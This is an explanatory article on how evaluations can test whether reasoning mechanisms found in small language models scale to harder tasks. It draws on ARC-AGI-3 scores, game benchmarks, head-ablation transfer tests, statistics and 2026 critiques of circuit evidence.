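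The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 did no better than Kimi K3 or the older Claude Fable 5, within the margin of error. This suggests that the jump to 30% on ARC-AGI-3 overstates how much Opus 5 had improved at unfamiliar games in general, though it doesn't show that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3.

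### Rules written down as symbols

The best players often write down a game's rules in symbols. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 refer to two coloured mechanisms and the other numbers are their target lengths, so the note assigns values to variables much as a line of code does. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

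Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, requires a model to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 with Schema scored about 99% on the public games, but that score includes results from Claude Fable 5, because the researchers reran Opus 4.8's weaker games with Fable 5 and kept the better result. Without a special harness, Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same set.

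An open-weight model can also do well with enough support. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) let Qwen3.8-Flash-Next record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of design, training and computing choices.

These results fit the view that symbols are mainly external tools for networks that work differently inside, but they don't establish it. A model has to understand its own notes to use them, and looking up what "8" refers to is the kind of task that retrieval heads perform. A harness also can't make up for every weakness. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in one game but left it at zero in another.

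### Chess, poker and Werewolf

ARC-AGI-3 has no opponents, so it doesn't test whether a model can anticipate someone who is trying to win. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games of chess. None of the models beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at human amateur level, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

The study appeared in July 2026 but tested models from 2025, so it doesn't show how well current models play. It also can't show a limit of transformers, since the Leela network is a transformer and looks several moves ahead in a single pass. Liu and colleagues substantially improved a small model, Qwen3-8B, by training it on chess, which suggests that too little chess training was part of the problem.

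Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025, has models play each other. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings in February 2026, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. The chess rankings use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points between them. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how a model would do against a strong human player or a chess engine.

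The same two models also led in Werewolf, where villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Kelly says the models noticed when a player's votes didn't match that player's statements. This requires connecting each statement to the right speaker, which is a form of binding, but the game also requires judging who is lying and persuading others. The platform added poker at the same time, with a tournament in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Poker tests decisions under uncertainty, since players can't see each other's cards.

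Kelly describes the models' approach to chess as pattern recognition and intuition, and notes that their written reasoning refers to concepts such as king safety and pawn structure. These explanations are weak evidence of how the models choose moves, because a model can write a sensible explanation for a move it chose in some other way.

Commercial games also provide some evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorised that challenge, although it may well have learned useful strategies from the first Slay the Spire.

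### Why the scores don't identify a mechanism

The standard-harness results are strong evidence that models became much better at planning in unfamiliar games during 2026. It is unclear whether symbol-like mechanisms contributed to this improvement.

A test score alone can't establish whether a network contains heads that track roles. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 99.9% depending on the harness and the reasoning setting, but its weights were the same throughout, so any such heads were present in its worst run as well as its best. Training on similar games, or a program that stores the rules, could also produce a high score without these heads.

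Yang and colleagues found the full three-stage circuit even in small models released in 2024. The leading models of March 2026 very probably had something similar, yet they scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. If they did, having the circuit wasn't enough, and the later rise in scores must have come from something else, such as better memory, more purposeful exploration or a more reliable version of the same circuit. Only the last of these would mean that the small-task mechanism had scaled, but leaderboard scores would look the same in all three cases.

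## How evaluations can test whether a mechanism scales

Test scores alone can't identify a mechanism, so researchers have to decide in advance which results would support each claim about scaling, which would count against it, and which would leave it open.

| Claim | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Heads from a small task also do work on harder problems | Switching them off hurts algebra or planning much more than switching off control heads, and barely affects tasks that need no abstraction | Switching them off hurts algebra or planning no more than switching off control heads, and no backup heads take over | Performance falls on every task |
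| Depth | The mechanism keeps working at every step of a long chain | Swapping two roles at any step changes the answer as predicted, in chains of 4 steps and of 64 | The swap works in short chains but not in long ones that the model still solves | Accuracy falls as chains get longer, but nobody has checked the mechanism |
| Sufficiency | The mechanism accounts for most of the model's success | Most of the success survives when only the mechanism keeps its normal activity | Little survives, although the mechanism itself still works | Most survives, but the intact part is large enough to contain several mechanisms |

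To test the depth claim, researchers could take the swap that Li and Webb used to measure the flip rate and apply it at steps 5, 20 and 35 of a 40-step chain. If the model tracks roles throughout, swapping two variables at any of these steps should produce the same wrong answer that a program would give after that swap.

The usual measure for the sufficiency claim is faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate as

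*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the right answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer. Faithfulness compares *m* in a run with only the circuit intact, a run with nothing intact and a normal run. If those values were 4, −2 and 6, faithfulness would be 6/8, or 75%. That score would support the claim only if a random set of components of the same size scored much lower.

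### The transfer test

To test the reuse claim, researchers find heads on a small task and switch them off on hard ones:

1. Find the heads that track roles in ABA and ABB puzzles. Each should pass the three checks that Li and Webb applied to their small networks: patching the head changes the answer as predicted, the head attends to the right tokens, and its output depends on the role rather than the word.
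2. Write down the list of heads, the control heads, the method of switching them off and the loss that would count as reuse. Publish this plan before running any hard problem.
3. Switch the heads off on new puzzles. If the model still solves them, the list is wrong or backup heads have taken over.
4. Switch the heads off on harder problems, such as algebra with invented variable names and planning with renamed actions.
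5. Do the same with sets of control heads from the same layers.
6. Run both kinds of ablation on comparison tasks that need no abstraction, such as recalling facts.

Without a fixed list, researchers could try many sets of heads and report the one with the largest effect. They could also choose the number of heads this way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) avoids this by ablating every number of heads from none to half the model and comparing each result with ablations of five random sets. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads one after another and compares the decline in GSM8K scores with the decline when heads are removed in random orders.

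The list of heads also has to be stable across problems. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how narrowly they focus on particular sentences in a model's written reasoning. The heads' scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. A correlation near zero would have meant the ranking was mostly chance.

Testing the heads as a group makes sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied head activity from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect on a small Qwen model, but copying a set of heads together did.

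The result can depend on how heads are switched off. In a pilot for their contest experiments, Park and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average. Doing this to five reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did doing it to five heads from the original model's circuit. They chose to set outputs to zero instead, partly because an average means little when solutions vary so much in length and content. A cautious evaluation would use both methods and count only effects that appear with both.

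Nguyen and colleagues have come closest to a complete transfer test, using their letter problems as the small task and the MMLU knowledge test as the comparison. When they removed only the heads for a single decision, such as which fact to use, MMLU scores in Qwen3-8B and phi-4 fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Scores fell more in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Removing a small, specific set of heads therefore gives a cleaner test in some models but not all.

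### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers find 30 role-tracking heads in each of two models, P and Q. The models have the same scores when intact and when control heads are turned off. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Percentage correct | Nothing off | Control heads off | Role heads off in P | Role heads off in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA/ABB puzzles | 98 | 96 | 5 | 5 |
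| Algebra with invented names | 80 | 77 | 52 | 52 |
| Planning with renamed actions | 70 | 68 | 49 | 49 |
| Recalling facts | 81 | 79 | 77 | 54 |

In both models, switching off the role heads costs 25 points more on algebra than switching off control heads (77 − 52). On facts, the extra cost is 2 points in P and 25 points in Q. The part of the loss that is specific to algebra is therefore

P: 25 − 2 = 23 points
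Q: 25 − 25 = 0 points

The result for P is good evidence of reuse. In Q, the heads seem to matter for everything, perhaps because they help the model read its prompt. A study that left out the facts would have reported the same finding for both models.

Even when the comparison tasks include fact questions, general damage can look like reuse if the hard problems have more steps. Suppose an ablation lowers the reliability of every step in every task from 99.5% to 97%. Accuracy on a one-step fact question falls by 2.5 points, but accuracy on a 20-step algebra problem falls from 90% (0.995²⁰) to 54% (0.97²⁰), although the damage isn't specific to algebra. The comparison tasks should therefore have as many steps as the hard ones. For example, the algebra problem could be compared with a set of 20 fact questions that counts as correct only if every answer is right.

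### Choosing control heads

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that removing any components reduces what a network can do, so it counts only the loss beyond what removing control components causes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) matches its controls by layer, removing the same number of random heads as induction heads from each layer.

But random heads can differ greatly in importance. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, switched off three random early-layer heads, one at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Switching off two of them changed the model's score on school word problems by less than 2 points each, while switching off the third cut it by 45 points. A control set that happened to include the third head could hide a real effect.

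Mishra recommends comparing a head with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers. Using twenty control sets would also simplify the statistics, because if the role heads were no different from a random set, they would do the most damage of the 21 sets less than 5% of the time.

In some models, no choice of controls will isolate a mechanism's effect. Chen and colleagues found that removing logic heads hurt Qwen3 models much more than removing random heads, but Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped sharply in both cases. A pilot run can identify such fragile models before the main test.

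Mishra's other results suggest that a pattern like Q's could be common. Mishra ranked heads by how much they matter for reasoning and by how much they matter in general, to try to separate the two groups. The two rankings differed no more than two reasoning rankings computed from different data. This evidence comes from small models in one family, and heads chosen for their role in ABA puzzles may be more specialised, but a clean result like P's is far from certain.

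### Scoring a damaged model

Researchers should let the damaged model write its own solution from the beginning. If it only finishes a solution that the intact model wrote, the answer is usually in the text already. In the four models Mishra tested, the typical probability of the correct answer at that point was at least 99.6%, so scoring only the answer revealed little about which heads mattered.

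Evaluations should also record how often the damaged model gives a readable answer, because a model that can no longer state its result may still be able to work it out. In Mishra's most damaging pruning runs on two small models, only 56% to 64% of answers still had the right format.

A shared answer format can also make a mechanism look reused when it isn't. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads from a symbolic task partly carried over to a version in ordinary language. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might have handled the answer rather than the evidence. The hard problems in a transfer test should therefore require a different kind of answer than the puzzles do.

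The outcome may also vary by task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) used film reviews to find task-recognition heads, then switched off the top 3% and tested the models on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on three of the datasets but fell less on two others. The plan should therefore specify how many of the hard tasks must show an effect, or researchers could call almost any mixture of results a success.

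### How many problems the test needs

Suppose an intact model solves 80% of the problems and researchers want to detect a fall to 70%. They would normally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. Each condition then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 problems

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting smaller effects requires far more problems, about 1,090 for a drop in score from 80% to 75%. With only the 30 problems from one year's AIME, the two scores would have to differ by about 22 points to be statistically significant.

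Using the same problems in both conditions usually reduces the number of problems needed, because a hard problem tends to be hard in both. Comparing the loss on algebra with the loss on facts requires more problems, because it involves four uncertain scores instead of two. Detecting a 10-point difference between the losses takes about 580 problems per condition.

Testing on more problems doesn't remove uncertainty about which heads belong on the list. Mishra measured how much accuracy depended on the ranking method, repeating the whole procedure with new samples for ranking the heads. The effect's standard deviation across repetitions was 6 to 10 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 17 to 21 points in the 7-billion-parameter models. Researchers should therefore select the heads several times, using different puzzles each time, and report how much the results vary.

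### A difficulty ladder

A model may fail on a hard problem because the problem requires a long chain of steps, has many variables, uses an unfamiliar rule or needs a long answer. Many tests change several of these at once. For instance, each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi lengthens both the chain of moves and the answer, which is partly why researchers dispute what the collapse in models' accuracy on larger puzzles means.

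A difficulty ladder changes one factor at a time. It could use simple problems with invented variable names, such as *zeb* = 7, *mip* = *zeb* + 4 and *dra* = *mip* + 5, where the model has to find *dra* and the answer is 16.

| Factor | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Composition depth | The answer depends on a chain of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 assignments | The prompt has 40 assignments, and the rest are irrelevant |
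| Number of variables | The prompt has 5, 10, 20 or 40 assignments | The answer depends on a chain of 4 |
| Novelty of the rule | The rule is familiar, or the prompt defines it | The calculation, depth and number of variables |
| Length of the answer | The model reports 1, 4 or 16 values | The prompt has 16 separate chains of 4 |

An evaluation could vary novelty alone by writing one version of a problem with the formula 2*a* + *b* and another with a new symbol, *a* ◇ *b*, which the prompt defines as 2*a* + *b*. The arithmetic is identical, so any gap in accuracy comes from having to learn and apply the definition.

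The effect of answer length is harder to isolate. Asking for every value along a single chain lengthens the answer, but it also makes the model write down intermediate steps that it could then use. Asking for one value from each of several separate chains avoids this, because the value of one chain doesn't help with another.

Taking the *n*th root of a model's accuracy at depth *n* gives its average reliability per step. In an invented example, a model scores 92% at depth 8 and 40% at depth 32, so its reliability per step falls from 99.0% to 97.2%. If reliability had stayed at 99.0%, the model would have scored about 72% at depth 32, so the ordinary build-up of errors doesn't explain the whole drop. Repeating the role swap at each depth would show whether the model had lost track of the variables or had started to make more arithmetic mistakes.

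The ladder should also include separate scores for finding a rule and applying it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) did this with 214 pairs of matching school word problems. Two models had similar scores when they solved the problems directly, but when they had to apply their own general solutions to new numbers, one was right 86.9% of the time and the other 72.0%.

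### Written reasoning, tools and checkers

Written reasoning, tools and checkers can each take over part of a mechanism's job, so evaluators should run every problem with and without them.

- Without written reasoning, a one-token answer shows how much of the chain the model can complete in a single pass.
- With code, the computer stores the variables. If switching off the role heads hurts a model only when it can't run code, the heads do real work that a tool can replace.
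- With a checker, the model can retry failed steps, so evaluators should record the success rate of first attempts too.

Evaluators also need to keep the harness the same, since one model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered. They then estimated how long a person would take on problems that each model solves half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes.

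The figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019, but the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. Another model estimated some of the human times. Ward and colleagues describe the three minutes as a lower bound, because models trained to reason first rarely have to answer immediately. A low score in this condition may therefore understate what a model can do in one pass.

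Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that as pretraining improves, models generally get better at reasoning without writing it down (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). Evaluators therefore can't assume that a limit they measure in one model will apply to the next.

When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may not depend on every step. Bogdan and colleagues test how much a sentence matters by generating many continuations with it and many with a different sentence in its place, then comparing the final answers. In one example, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence began a conversion to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance,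 presumably because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

### Unpublished and generated problems

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, but in a transfer test it can also hide a mechanism. If the model has memorized the answer to an algebra problem, switching off its role-tracking heads may not affect its answer, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them for algebra.

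Unpublished problems reduce this risk, which is why Ward and colleagues don't publish their datasets. But testing a company's model on a private problem sends the problem to the company. Evaluators need an agreement that the company won't train on it, or they should use each problem only once.

A program can generate an unlimited supply of problems by choosing new names and numbers for every run. The model may still have learned the template, so the program should also vary the structure. For the ladder, this means drawing a new pattern of dependencies each time.

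Evaluators can measure contamination by pairing each published problem with a new one of the same form. A higher score on the published set suggests that the model was trained on those problems, but the new problems might just be harder. Testing a model whose training ended before the problems were published on both sets would help separate these explanations, because neither set could have been in its training data.

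### The 2026 criticisms of circuit evidence

Several papers from 2026 question the circuits that researchers have reported. One problem is that a comparison of two circuits can depend on how ties are broken. The overlap that Sheng and Fu measured between two models' leading heads fell from 0.67 to 0.03 when ties were broken at random, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

A high overlap between circuits can be barely above chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, but in one of the models they tested, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend that every study state how it extracted the circuit, how it handled ties, what level of detail it compared and how much overlap chance would produce. A transfer test depends less on overlap because it measures the effect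 of turning the heads off, but ties can still affect which heads are selected.

Another problem is that one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the score of the circuit extracted from each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms.

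A circuit can also fail to carry over between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

To fix this, they group the examples by which components matter for each, then extract a separate circuit for every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proven mechanisms. For a transfer test, this means finding heads on several versions of the ABA puzzle, with different layouts and numbers of examples, and checking whether one list of heads works for all of them.

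Single neurons are a poor basis for a transfer test. Mishra found that measurements of a single neuron's importance were mostly noise, and that only measurements of groups of about 100 neurons were reproducible. Removing such a group made the model worse in 45 of 50 cases, although the effects of removing its neurons individually added up to an improvement in all 50. Attention heads are large enough to avoid this problem.

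*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) raises a more formal objection. Many interpretations come from a stand-in network, such as a transcoder, instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the stand-in's features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap between the 20 most active transcoder features to 0.57, or about 14 or 15 shared features. Rephrasing the whole sentence could reduce it to 0.31, or about nine.

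Examples like these can't rule out worse cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore use formal verification, which calculates a limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer over an entire region of inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, training designed with verification in mind lowered this limit by about 90%. But even then, the method could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 leading features that they would stay active. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym edits.

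This objection applies less to a transfer test, which switches off heads in the model itself, than to the studies of planned words in text, which relied on stand-in networks. Those studies partly guarded against the problem by changing the features they had found and observing the output. Future studies could repeat these checks with reworded prompts and report the worst result as well as the average.

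### What outside evaluators can do

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the model | The difficulty ladder, altered problems, and runs with and without tools |
| Full written reasoning, and control over whether the model reasons | Tests without written steps, and tests that replace individual sentences |
| Reading and changing internal activity | The transfer test, role swaps and sufficiency tests |
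| Searchable training data and earlier versions of the model | Checks for contamination, and studies of when a mechanism appeared |

Evaluators with ordinary access can measure how accuracy changes with depth or with unfamiliar names. A model that handles 32-step chains of invented variables must keep track of them somehow, so its success is useful evidence about its ability, but not about particular attention heads. Outsiders can run every test on models with public weights, but they can't assume that a closed model works the same way.

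A company could allow a transfer test without releasing its weights. Outside researchers could publish the plan and write the code, and the company could run the code and return only the scores. The researchers would need a way to confirm that the company ran the agreed code on the agreed version of the model. They would also need the results for every control set, since the company could otherwise report only the favourable ones.

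The transfer test requires relatively little from the company, because switching off a head is technically simple. Tracing a complete circuit through the strongest models is much harder, and Ladner and Althoff write that methods applied to the real model don't yet scale that far. For now, a sufficiency test on such a model would probably have to rely on stand-in networks, which have the weaknesses Ladner and Althoff describe.

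### Why a failed transfer test doesn't limit capability

If switching off the ABA heads doesn't affect a model's performance on algebra, that counts against the reuse claim for that model, provided the test was large enough and backup heads didn't take over. It doesn't show that the model is bad at algebra, or even that it does algebra without tracking roles, because other heads could track them.

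*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that several models use different attention heads to work out who receives the milk in a sentence about John and Mary. GPT-2 Small relies mainly on heads that copy the right name, Pythia 1B on heads that attend to the previous token, and OLMo 1B on heads that suppress the repeated name. Pythia and OLMo both answer correctly almost every time, but someone who looked only for GPT-2's mechanism in Pythia could wrongly conclude that Pythia lacked the ability.

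Researchers therefore have to find the heads again in each new model. They should also keep the transfer test separate from judgements about what a model can do. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model can carry out a long plan should test the intact model with the written reasoning, tools and retries it would have in normal use.
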